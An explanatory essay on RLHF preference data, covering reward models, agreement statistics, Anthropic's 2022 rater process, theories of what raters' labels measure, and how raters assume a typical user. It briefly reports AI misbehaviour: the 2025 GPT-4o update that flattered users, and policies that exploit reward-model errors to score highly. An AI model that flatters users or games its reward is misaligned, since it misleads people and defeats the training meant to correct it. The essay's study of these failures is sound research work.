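# Untrained raters' judgements as ground truth for preference data in reinforcement learning from human feedback

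## How human comparisons become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards responses that people judge to be good. A person, called a rater, reads a request and two responses to it, and picks the better one. AI developers pay raters to do this many thousands of times, then train on the choices as if each were ground truth, the machine-learning term for the answer that counts as correct in training or testing. Raters often have no expertise in the subject and only brief instruction in the task. Whether the judgements of such untrained raters can serve as ground truth depends partly on the raters and partly on how developers use their choices.

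### From a choice to a score

In pre-training, developers train a language model on a huge body of writing to predict what comes next. The resulting model tends to reproduce whatever the writing contained, including harmful speech, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out. Developers then usually fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, but this has limits. Liu, Shi and Sun's statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), observes that qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness are hard to capture in a single correct answer, and that people find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write the ideal one.

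The running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on several models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One response gives only a name, Jacob Zuma. The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater prefers the second response. The record of that choice, called a preference label, contains the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, but not the rater's reason. The label would be the same whether the rater knew the right name, liked the caution, or simply liked the fuller answer.

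Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which can score any response to any prompt. It is usually a language model whose final layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. In the last step, developers tune the language model itself, called the policy. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from the model it started as (a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two). Without it, the policy may learn to write responses that score highly because of the reward model's errors, not because they are better. The raters take no part in this step, so the training relies on the reward model's estimate of what they would have chosen.

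To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are connected. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. If response A has the score r_A and response B the score r_B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If 75% of raters choose A, then 1 + exp(−gap) must equal 1/0.75, or 4/3, so exp(−gap) is 1/3 and the gap is ln 3, about 1.1. A 90% majority needs a gap of ln 9, about 2.2. Training a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices, taken together, as probable as possible. Often only one rater judges each pair, and only once, so the model has to estimate a probability such as 75% from similar pairs.

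The predicted probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their reward scores. Adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a score means nothing on its own. The labels are also relative. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert stresses that the chosen response is often not correct in any absolute sense. It is better than the one shown next to it, but both may be wrong.

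Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular shortcut that does away with the separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. For a policy that is already the best possible under the penalised objective, the score gap between two responses satisfies

r_A − r_B = β × [log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B))]

where π is the probability that the tuned policy gives a response, π_ref is the probability under the starting model, and β is the strength of the penalty. If tuning has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B, the bracket comes to ln 4, and the implied gap is about 1.4 times β. Developers put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and fit the policy to the labels directly. For anyone worried about the labels this changes little. DPO trains on the same choices by the same raters, and it keeps the same assumptions about how people choose.

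Those assumptions are strong. They require each response to a given prompt to have one underlying score that all raters share, and they treat any choice of the lower-scoring response as a random slip, which is more likely when the scores are close. Liu and colleagues note that real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated scores.

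The 75% preference for A could come from a close call on which every rater would pick A three times out of four, or from two camps, with three-quarters of the raters always picking A and the rest always picking B because they want something else from an answer. The reward model learns a gap of 1.1 in both cases. If the camps are the same size, the gap is zero, just as it would be if none of the raters had a preference.

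A common fix is to give each rater a reliability number that multiplies the gap. At a gap of 1.1, a rater with a reliability of 2 picks A 90% of the time, and a rater with a reliability of 0 picks at random. This handles careless raters reasonably well but helps much less with the two camps, because in the model all raters still share one ranking and differ only in how closely they follow it. Liu and colleagues also object that one fixed number per person is too crude, because the same rater may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less reliable on others.

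### Noise, bias and agreement

Averaging many judgements reduces noise, the random error that varies from one judgement to the next, but not bias, which shifts judgements in one direction.

Raters' judgements contain a lot of noise. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of responses that draw on stored information about the user, had ten raters judge the same pairs again after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement would be expected at this rate if each rater had a favourite in every pair and picked it four times out of five, since 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The sample is small, but each rater's choices were compared with their own earlier ones, so differences in taste between raters cannot explain the mismatch.

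Collecting labels from more raters per pair reduces the effect of individual mistakes. If three raters are each right 72% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right about 81% of the time. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the majority of three labels agreed with the researchers' own labels 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single label. The gain is smaller than independent mistakes would give, perhaps because the raters shared some of their mistakes, or because the researchers' labels contained mistakes too, in which case even perfect raters would sometimes have disagreed with them.

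If all raters lean towards longer responses and the shorter response in some pair is better, a majority vote will pick the wrong one, whether there are three raters or three hundred. The raters will also agree with each other, but agreement is a poor test of quality because people can give the same answer for a bad reason. Two people with different needs can also disagree about a pair and each be right about what would help them.

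Judging raters by their agreement with the researchers treats the researchers' judgements as the truth. In the summarisation project, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Agreement among the researchers ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. The last figure suggests that much of the disagreement came from people missing something or reading the task differently, rather than from settled differences in taste, though people who discuss their judgements also tend to conform.

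Raw percentages need a baseline, too. Two people who flip coins will agree on half of all pairs. A chance-corrected measure, of which Cohen's kappa is the best known, takes away the agreement that luck alone would produce and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two raters each mark 90 of the same 100 responses as harmless and the other 10 as harmful. If they assigned these labels at random, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of the responses. If they actually agree on 85%, kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is poor. When raters choose between two responses and pick each side about half the time, chance agreement is 50%, and the same 85% gives a kappa of 0.70. Kappa corrects only for chance agreement, so two raters who always pick the longer response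 can score a perfect 1.

### How Anthropic collected its 2022 data

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic gathered comparisons for an early assistant. The models were far weaker than today's, but the paper is still useful because the researchers were open about how much they left to the raters, and because other developers still use parts of the data.

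The researchers wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let the raters interpret both words as they saw fit. OpenAI, in the same year, gave its raters detailed written instructions. A rater opened a chat window and asked for help with any text-based task. At each turn the model offered two responses. In the helpfulness task, the rater chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from it. In the harmlessness task, the rater tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. Raters could mark how strongly they preferred a response, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. This produced about 162,000 comparisons, 118,000 of them for helpfulness.

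The raters were US-based workers with a "Masters" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk and freelancers from Upwork. The researchers noticed early on that roughly twenty prolific workers had produced about 80% of the data. They read those workers' dialogues, judged how sophisticated and varied the writing was, and kept working with the ones they rated well. They did not select anyone for label quality. They conjectured that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge responses better, and writing was much easier to check than labels.

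The conjecture is plausible, but the researchers' own attempt to check it gave it little support. They had raters review each other's conversations, then compared how people did as reviewers with spot-checks of how well they wrote, and the two matched poorly. This does not refute the conjecture, because the reviewing scores were unreliable. Harder topics led to more disagreement, so the more ambitious writers often got lower marks. The researchers also hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would make up for light vetting. Combining many judgements does reduce random error, but a couple of dozen people is a small crowd, and collecting more labels from them will not remove the effect of a taste that most of them share.

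A pop-up gave the raters basic instructions, a longer page took them through examples of good and bad responses, and the researchers gave their regular workers guidance every day on Slack. The longer page warned that the model makes up facts and websites, and told raters to view any web link "with great suspicion". Even so, Bai and colleagues report that raters often preferred responses with links that did not work, although they could have checked a link with one click. More raters with the same habit would only have added more labels in favour of invented websites.

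The raters agreed with the researchers' own choices about 63% of the time on average, which the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. Assuming chance agreement of 50%, that is a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.54 for the raters in the summarisation project, who had 77% agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 72.6% agreement among OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, but OpenAI had screened those raters, partly for agreement with its researchers.

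The 63% figure comes from only about 320 examples, so it has a margin of error of around five points either way. Bai and colleagues also suspected that the sample was a poor one, because their reward model predicted the raters' choices several points less accurately on it than on the full test set. Open conversation is hard to judge, and even OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other only about 65% of the time on the most difficult summaries. Single labels in this dataset are therefore weak evidence of what the researchers would have chosen, but the figure doesn't show how much of the disagreement came from carelessness and how much from a different idea of "helpful".

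Some evidence also supports using the raters' judgements. The largest reward model, trained to predict the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters themselves did. This is consistent with much of the disagreement being noise, some of which training averaged out. But the raters' choices may not fully explain the result, because the reward models had undergone "preference model pretraining" before they learned from those choices. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic had built to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward models picked the intended answer 86% of the time, against a reported average of 75% for people.

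The reward model's few confident mistakes all followed the same pattern. In the worst one, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know. The other response is fluent and detailed but gets the number of electors wrong, and the reward model strongly preferred it. Researchers had written both responses by hand, so the pair was unlike anything in the training data, and the raters don't deserve all the blame. But raters who favour a response for including a link, without clicking on it, are poorly placed to teach a reward model to penalise false detail.

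### Where human preferences enter training now

Human choices are still part of the process in 2026. Anthropic's September system card (a public report on a model's testing) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 says the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". According to Lambert, developers now buy much of this data from specialist vendors, with long instruction documents and weekly deliveries. He describes a six-week contract worth about $500,000 as small. It is not publicly known how much of the preference data behind the latest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

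Raters' choices are also used alongside other training signals. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full recipe for a model built at Amazon. Training has eight stages, and the stages with rewards that a program can check, such as those for mathematics and code, come early. The stage that uses a reward model comes last, because that reward is the easiest to game and the developers wanted the policy to spend as little time on it as possible. They collected no new human labels. For this stage they used an existing reward model and about 76,000 prompts from Anthropic's 2022 data, without the raters' choices.

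Ordinary users have become raters too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter people and validate their doubts and anger. Among other changes, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been restraining flattery, and it notes that user feedback can favour agreeable responses. Small-scale tests with users before the launch had looked good, and OpenAI gave them more weight than some expert testers' concerns. It began withdrawing the update three days after release. Users' clicks were biased in the same direction in training and in testing, so the test could not reveal the bias even though there was no shortage of raters.

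### Two questions in one choice

In one example on Anthropic's instruction page, a user who owns a cat has just got a dog and asks how to introduce them. One possible response says that the pets sound cute and asks the user to describe them. The page marks this down as friendly but indirect, but a rater could easily prefer it, taking it as warm interest or as a sensible question to ask before giving advice. Two raters who disagree about this response may still agree on what makes a good answer. Both may value warmth and dislike stalling, but disagree about which one the response shows.

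Anthropic's raters wrote the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted. A rater who judges responses to a stranger's request must first imagine that stranger, and the label doesn't record whom the rater imagined. Each choice reflects both how the rater interpreted the response and how good the rater thought it was.

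## Deciding what the labels are meant to measure

Nobody can judge whether labels are reliable until the designer has said what they should match. The 63% agreement between Anthropic's raters and its researchers is poor if the raters were meant to choose as the researchers would have. But if they were meant to show what ordinary people find helpful, a rater who disagreed with a researcher was not necessarily wrong, and the figure is weak evidence about the quality of the labels.

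Social scientists face this problem whenever they measure something like prejudice or trust. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that anyone evaluating generative AI should borrow social scientists' methods. They separate debate about what a concept means from debate about how to measure it, and they want people with different perspectives to have a say in what it means.

### Three jobs for a rater

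In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Steve Coyne of the University of Toronto distinguishes three jobs raters might be doing. They might extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, give evidence about something, or exercise authority as representatives of the public.

If raters are meant to stand in for the designers, they should answer as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. OpenAI took this approach in its InstructGPT project. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to "our preferences", and they used 75% agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing raters.

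Raters who give evidence can be right when the designers are wrong, so the designers have a reason to change their minds. The evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's opinion, such as whether people find a joke offensive.

Authority gives the developer a reason to act on the raters' judgements even if the developer still thinks they are wrong. No single rater has this authority, but Coyne suggests that a group can have it, as a sort of "mini-legislature", if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer consents to its authority.

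The choice of job affects almost every decision about how to collect the labels:

| The raters' job | Whom to recruit | How to word the question | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who tend to choose as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' own labels, or with each other | Majority vote |
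| Give evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Inter-rater agreement | Usually a majority vote |
| Give evidence about community opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Not by agreement, with the designers or between raters | Keep the percentages |
| Exercise authority | A random or representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Not by agreement, with the designers or between raters | By a fair rule, with majority vote as the usual starting point |

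For opinion and authority, Coyne mostly lists checks to avoid. A designer can still usefully compare the sample with the population, look for raters who click without reading, and see whether a second sample gives similar percentages.

### One response, four readings

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a fast way to lose weight. The assistant suggests five days on nothing but water, and adds that the user should see a doctor first. When a hundred raters judge whether this response is harmful, thirty say yes and seventy say no.

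If the raters' job is to apply the designers' judgement, and company policy rules out recommending long fasts, the seventy raters are wrong, however large a majority they form. The designers then correct the labels and perhaps rewrite the instructions.

If "harmful" means that people who follow the advice tend to get hurt, then whether the advice is harmful is a question of fact, and the seventy votes are evidence only if the raters know about fasting. The usual argument for using many raters is Condorcet's jury theorem. If raters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of 101 raters is right about 98% of the time. But if each is right only 40% of the time, because a mistaken belief is common, the majority is right about 2% of the time. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters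 almost never meet the theorem's assumptions, although weaker versions of it exist. Raters who have read the same diet advice are not independent, and ten doctors would be more useful than a hundred such raters.

If the designers want to know what the public thinks, the 30% figure is their finding. Neither group of raters has made an error, and recording the response as "not harmful" discards that finding.

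If the raters have the authority to decide by majority vote, the assistant may give this advice, and the thirty have been outvoted. If most of the thirty have had eating disorders, there is a fairness argument for giving their votes more weight, but agreement statistics can't settle it. The standard reward model treats disagreement as random mistakes. This is reasonable when raters are applying a policy or estimating a fact, but it makes little sense when they are reporting opinions or casting votes.

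Designers can run into trouble when they mix different things that labels could measure. InstructGPT's raters were told to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne notes that a rater could take "harmless" to refer to OpenAI's idea of harm, the public's or the rater's own. Raters will guess differently, which may partly explain why agreement in such projects is often low.

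A panel can give evidence and have authority at once. Courts, for example, choose jurors at random and also expect them to get at the truth. But a developer that drops raters for disagreeing with its staff cannot then present the rest as representatives of the public. Coyne warns that this can become "responsibility laundering", in which the company appears to share the blame for a harmful response while keeping control of the decisions behind it.

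### Who assigns the jobs

Coyne mainly advises designers to split the task into dimensions, each with its own raters, question and method of combining answers, rather than look for one rater role that suits a whole dataset. Designers should mostly decide whether an assistant sounds excited or neutral, since the product is theirs. Community opinion determines whether quoting an offensive song lyric is acceptable, while whether a dose is correct is a matter of fact. In his view, representatives of the public should decide whether an assistant says who won the 2020 US election or declines to answer. Even "helpful" may need splitting into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

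This is good advice, but the examples show how hard it is to apply. Coyne treats raters' judgements about the dose as evidence because the designers know no more about it than the raters do. But untrained raters have no advantage over the designers either, and by his own rule for recruitment, pharmacists should be the ones judging. The election example is more awkward because who won is a fact, so a developer could reasonably treat the question as one of accuracy and have the model answer it. If the developer lets a panel decide instead, the panel may vote for the model to withhold a true answer.

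Someone has to choose the job for each dimension and decide which dimension wins when two conflict. Coyne says the choice depends first on whether the answer to the question is a fact, a community's opinion, or something that neither can settle. He then weighs the developer's rights over its product, the need to keep somebody accountable, and the case for democratic control. These considerations conflict, and in practice the developer weighs them. He proposes treating conflicts between dimensions as one more question to assign to designers, evidence or representatives, but someone must make that assignment too.

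Holding a vote does not solve this problem, because any vote needs rules about who takes part and how their votes count, and the people affected could reasonably reject those rules. Steingrüber and Baum call this a bootstrapping problem, because the procedure meant to justify the outcome also needs to be justified. They also argue that RLHF is only a technique for building norms into a model. Experts, executives or the public could have chosen those norms, so hiring a thousand raters does not by itself make the result democratic.

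How much this matters depends on what alternatives users have. An assistant that refuses to order meat is a small nuisance to someone who can order it elsewhere, but on Steingrüber and Baum's account the refusal is much closer to coercion if that assistant has become the standard way to shop.

### Can a small sample have authority?

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) comes close to a test. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each person ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts and explained their rankings. The prompts were chosen because people might reasonably differ about the best answer. An AI model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and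 criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the document. It adopted some, deferred others, and set the rest aside because of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

By Coyne's criteria, these participants gave evidence about opinion but had no authority. OpenAI chose the prompts, admitted only people who could read English, and made the final decision itself. It had a serious reason to keep that decision, because the participants had judged single conversations and nobody had asked them to weigh dangers such as mass political persuasion.

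The main obstacles were that the raters were not selected at random and that the developer had not promised to abide by their judgements. Sample size mattered less, since a random sample of 1,000 estimates a percentage to within about three points, and twelve jurors can decide a criminal trial. Paying the raters was not an obstacle, because courts pay jurors too. A developer could select a panel at random and promise to abide by its decisions, for instance by announcing beforehand which decisions the panel will make, but the panel's authority would last only as long as the developer kept its promise.

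### Asking for opinions or asking raters to apply a rule

People who build hate-speech detectors face a simpler version of the same choice. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive labelling. In descriptive labelling, raters give their own views, so the dataset works like a detailed survey, which is what a researcher studying what people find hateful needs. In prescriptive labelling, raters apply one view that the designers have written into guidelines, as a company needs them to do when it enforces its content policy.

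To show the difference, Röttger and colleagues randomly assigned 60 raters to three groups of 20 and had all of them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group answered "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" Pairs of raters in this group agreed on 73.9% of posts on average. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was only 0.20, because they would have agreed on about 67% by chance. Another group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" using detailed guidelines, and reached 93.7% agreement and a kappa of 0.78.

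The control group answered the question about criteria with only a short definition. Its agreement was 72.5%, with a kappa of 0.15, no better than among people who reported their personal feelings. Raters who are told about criteria but not given them in detail seem to fall back on their own views. High agreement in the group with guidelines is evidence that raters could apply them, whether or not the guidelines set the right boundary.

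Prescriptive labelling makes disagreement fairly easy to interpret. Either a rater has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines are unclear, and the designers can fix either problem. Outsiders can also read the guidelines and object to them. In descriptive labelling, a disagreement may be a real difference of opinion or a mistake, and the labels alone do not show which. Descriptive labelling is also expensive. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and they cite a study of toxic language that used 641 raters for only 15 items.

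Anthropic's 2022 data falls between the two approaches. It records raters' personal views, as a survey does, but each comparison had only one rater, so nobody can tell how opinion was divided. Röttger and colleagues consider this sort of middle ground the worst option because the data neither captures a range of beliefs nor reflects one belief applied consistently.

### Seeing a feature and finding a violation

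A common way to apply a rule is to break it into parts. A forum might ask raters whether a comment contains obscene language, then have a program remove every comment that gets a yes. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) compared this method with asking raters directly whether a comment breaks the forum's rules. They found that the two methods gave different results, although logically they should agree.

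The researchers wrote four fictional codes, each of which banned three features. The dress code banned high skin exposure, text or images on clothing, and short shorts or skirts. The pet code for an apartment building banned large, poorly groomed or aggressive-looking dogs. The school meal policy covered sugar, fried food and missing fruit and vegetables, and the forum guidelines covered threats, obscenity and negative comments about characteristics such as race or religion. For each code they collected 2,000 photographs or comments, and 20 people judged every item in each condition. In total, they recruited 3,373 raters in the US and Canada through Mechanical Turk.

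Raters in the feature condition did not see the code. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if a rater marked at least one as present. Raters in the rule condition read the code, said whether the item violated it, and marked the features that justified their answer. The researchers call the conditions "descriptive" and "normative", but they use "descriptive" more broadly than Röttger and colleagues do, and include judgements by raters who follow detailed guidelines to decide whether a post is hate speech.

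The feature condition produced more violations under all four codes. On average, the share of raters finding a violation differed by less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and by between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. When the researchers tested each item separately, the labels differed significantly between the two conditions for 3.5% of comments and 37.8% of meals, and for 63% of the meals on which raters in the feature condition had disagreed most.

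Errors that add up across features could explain part of this. If a rater wrongly reports each absent feature 5% of the time, about 14% of items with none of the features will be marked as having at least one and count as violations. But this cannot explain why, for 11 of the 12 features, raters who knew the code were also less likely to say that the feature itself was present.

The answers may also have differed because raters who saw the code learned what the judgement was for. The researchers therefore ran a third condition, in which raters judged the features after learning, for example, that the dogs should not be out of place in small indoor spaces. These raters' answers still differed significantly from those in the rule condition. The order in which raters judged the features and the violation made no significant difference, and neither did whether the question was about violation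 or compliance.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could hurt someone. For example, a rater who would readily call a Labrador large may hesitate to bar it from its owner's home. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers also chose items in which at least one feature was arguably present, so the gap may be smaller in ordinary data.

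The difference also affected models trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on labels from each condition, then tested them on new items with labels from the rule condition. Models trained on feature labels were less accurate and wrongly classified more items as violations. The loss of accuracy was about the same as from adding 20–40% noise to the training labels, or from discarding 50–95% of the data. Using direct judgements of violation as ground truth, as this test does, is right for a system meant to judge as people do, but a school that wanted to know how many of its meals contained fried food would need the feature labels.

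These were classifiers rather than chatbots, but the result complicates Coyne's advice to split a task into dimensions. Even if raters score accuracy, tone and harm soundly, a formula that combines their scores may produce a harsher or more lenient verdict than the same raters would give the whole response. A designer who splits the task should therefore also collect some direct overall judgements and compare them with the formula's results.

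### When the public's reaction is the answer

The case for untrained raters is strongest when the labels are meant to measure taste, tone or everyday offence. If a designer wants to know whether a tone will strike people as cold, people's reactions are the answer, and no expert has a better one. Broadcasting regulators already apply this reasoning to offensive language. Ofcom, the British regulator, commissioned the polling company Ipsos to carry out the research in *Public attitudes towards offensive language on television, radio and video-on-demand* (2021). New Zealand's Broadcasting Standards Authority runs similar surveys so that its decisions "reflect current community attitudes" (*Language That May Offend In Broadcasting*, 2026).

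Training can spoil labels meant to measure raters' own opinions. In the hate-speech experiment, the raters with detailed guidelines agreed because they had stopped reporting their own views. A company enforcing a policy needs raters to set their views aside, but that would ruin a survey of public opinion.

Opinions about what is offensive also change over time. In its late 2025 survey, BSA found less tolerance for strong language than in 2021, partly reversing a long trend towards greater tolerance. Developers still reuse preference data from 2022, and its labels for offence may reflect a standard that has since changed.

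The argument works only if the raters belong to the public whose views the labels are meant to measure. Röttger and colleagues cite a study of eight countries in which people everywhere saw support for mass murder as very harmful, but differed widely over sexually explicit language. A few dozen American crowdworkers cannot represent the views of all eight countries. Even a representative sample may overlook a harm to a small group, because most people in the sample have never had to notice it.

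### The objection that preferences are the wrong target

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to treating preferences as the target, however well one samples them. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn and as their circumstances and the people around them change. They may also have no settled preference, or have adapted to something bad for them. And wanting something does not make it acceptable. Even if most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, that doesn't settle whether the model should write them. The flattering version of GPT-4o is a real example of the difference between what people like and what a model should do, since a good adviser does not simply tell people what they want to hear.

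Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead align each AI system with standards that suit its role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. They describe a good general assistant as one that admits it may not know what the user wants, helps people make hard choices without making the choices for them, and respects the interests of others.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still see a use for raters' choices. RLHF projects typically ask raters how well a response follows the instructions, or how harmless it is, rather than what they would personally like to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these answers "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, and think a model can learn a standard from them. They also accept that a single score can be adequate within a narrow task, such as planning a trip, because people usually know how they would trade time against comfort.

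If labels are meant to show whether a response meets a standard, designers have a reason not to count every rater equally. When most raters miss a demeaning stereotype, for example, their labels are poor evidence about harm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest recruiting the people most directly affected by a harm, or in some cases giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

The objection is convincing against thumbs-up clicks and bare questions such as "Which do you prefer?" It is weaker for tone and everyday offence, because an assistant cannot follow a rule against insulting people without some idea of what they find insulting. Under the alternative, people may not agree on the standards. Steingrüber and Baum worry that everyone affected could accept only a minimal set of standards, too limited to regulate a model's behaviour. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could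 use norms that people would hypothetically agree on, or that different groups could run different systems where this would not harm outsiders. But somebody, probably the developer again, would have to work out what people would have agreed to.

Developers can ask raters something like "Which response would a good assistant give this user?" instead of "Which response do you prefer?" The new wording is closer to what the developer wants to know, but raters then have to judge on behalf of another person, and the prompt may contain very little information about that person.

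## How raters fill in missing context, and what happens when it is supplied

Someone who asks an assistant "Is coffee good for you?" usually has a reason, but the reason isn't in the prompt. A rater choosing between two answers will still picture somebody, perhaps a healthy adult who drinks a few cups a day. People fill gaps like this whenever they read, and linguists and psychologists studied the habit long before anyone rated chatbots.

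### Why readers assume the typical case

The linguist Stephen Levinson stated the habit as a rule: "What is expressed simply is stereotypically exemplified." Speakers follow it by leaving out typical details and mentioning unusual ones, as when they say "male secretary", and listeners assume the typical details unless told otherwise. A stereotype, in this sense, is the set of features that a word brings to mind first, such as red for "tomato", and need not involve prejudice.

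Fischer and Engelhardt explain in *Stereotypical Inferences* where these features come from. The link between two ideas gets stronger each time a person meets them together, so its strength roughly reflects how often they go together in that person's experience. The resulting inferences are therefore generally reliable, but they go wrong when the experience is unrepresentative, for example when someone who never meets academics keeps reading newspaper stories about lazy ones.

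The inferences are also hard to suppress. Fischer, Engelhardt and Sytsma (2020), in *Inappropriate stereotypical inferences?*, illustrate this with a well-known riddle. A man dies in a car crash and his injured son goes to hospital, where the surgeon refuses to operate because the patient is the surgeon's son. Many readers get stuck because they assume the surgeon is a man and keep reasoning from that assumption even though it makes the story impossible.

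A rater who sees only the prompt is in the listener's position. But Levinson's rule works only if the speaker mentions anything unusual, and people who type a quick question to an assistant may not. Someone with high blood pressure, for example, may not know that it matters to a question about coffee. The rater then assumes that the user is typical, even though the user just didn't think to say more.

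Fischer and Engelhardt used the verb "see" to test whether competent speakers draw stereotypical inferences even where those inferences make no sense. What a person sees is normally in front of them, but "see" can also mean "understand", as in "I see your point", and then the object doesn't have to be in front of them. Twenty-one undergraduates, all native English speakers, listened to 76 sentences and rated the plausibility of each from 1 to 5. The 24 sentences used for the test varied the verb ("sees" or "is aware of"), the object (visible or abstract) and whether the object was in front or behind. For example, "Jack sees the problems he left behind" was paired with "Jack is aware of the problems he left behind".

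When the problems lay in Jack's past, the students rated the version with "sees" significantly lower than the other version (p = 0.009). If they had taken "sees" to mean only "understands", the two should have sounded about equally plausible. The choice of verb made no significant difference when the problems lay ahead, so "sees" does not seem to be generally awkward with abstract objects, though a sample of 21 is too small to rule that out. Nobody believes that past problems are literally in front of a person, but the students apparently went from "sees" to "in front" automatically and could not quite discard the idea when the sentence contradicted it.

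The experiment also measured the students' pupils, which widen with mental effort. The pupils widened after the sentences in which someone "sees" a thing behind them but not after the "is aware of" versions. This is only suggestive, because the overall statistical test was not significant. Fischer, Engelhardt and Sytsma later argued that plausibility ratings alone do not exclude other explanations. They added eye tracking to a study of verbs such as "appear" and "seem", and again found evidence that people made inferences the context had ruled out.

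### Does expertise protect against this?

Much philosophical work relies on judgements about imaginary cases. Experimental philosophers have shown that irrelevant details can sway such judgements, but they have mostly tested students and online workers, and critics reply that trained philosophers would do better. In *Philosophers' linguistic expertise*, Fischer, Engelhardt and Herbelot distinguish the advantages that philosophers might have. Philosophers have more practice with imaginary cases and may know more about the subject. They may also be better at handling language, which includes ignoring a word's usual associations when the context excludes them. For instance, a reader of a thought experiment about "zombies" who behave exactly like ordinary people has to ignore the word's association with rotting flesh.

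The evidence does not support the critics. Fischer and colleagues list eight earlier studies that compared philosophers with other people on moral questions, and in all eight, irrelevant factors or biases influenced the philosophers too. In some of these studies, the order of the cases affected specialists in ethics as much as it affected everyone else. In a new experiment, Fischer and colleagues compared how academic philosophers and psychology undergraduates handle language. The philosophers were better at applying concepts, but about as prone to inappropriate inferences from a word's most common meaning. Expertise does help with some things, since philosophers in another study they describe came closer than laypeople to the textbook answer in three of six thought experiments.

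A pharmacist knows better than most raters how coffee affects blood pressure, but may be just as likely to assume the user has no blood pressure problem.

Linguists have long had to think about this because they use native speakers' judgements of sentences as evidence. Maynes and Gross (2013), in *Linguistic Intuitions*, point out that a speaker may need time to imagine a situation in which a sentence would make sense. Instructions can also matter, since a speaker who is told that people often make mistakes with a set of sentences may hesitate to call them acceptable, however natural they sound. They also cite the linguist Carson Schütze, among others, on the danger of linguists judging their own examples, because their reaction to a sentence becomes hard to separate from their theory about it. Designers who check raters' labels against their own run a similar risk, because they know what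 they meant to ask in the prompt.

None of these studies tested people who rate chatbot responses. The students in Fischer and Engelhardt's experiment had about five seconds to answer, whereas a rater may spend several minutes on a pair and notice that a prompt is incomplete. The experiments make it plausible that raters assume a typical user without realising it, but they don't measure how often this changes a preference label.

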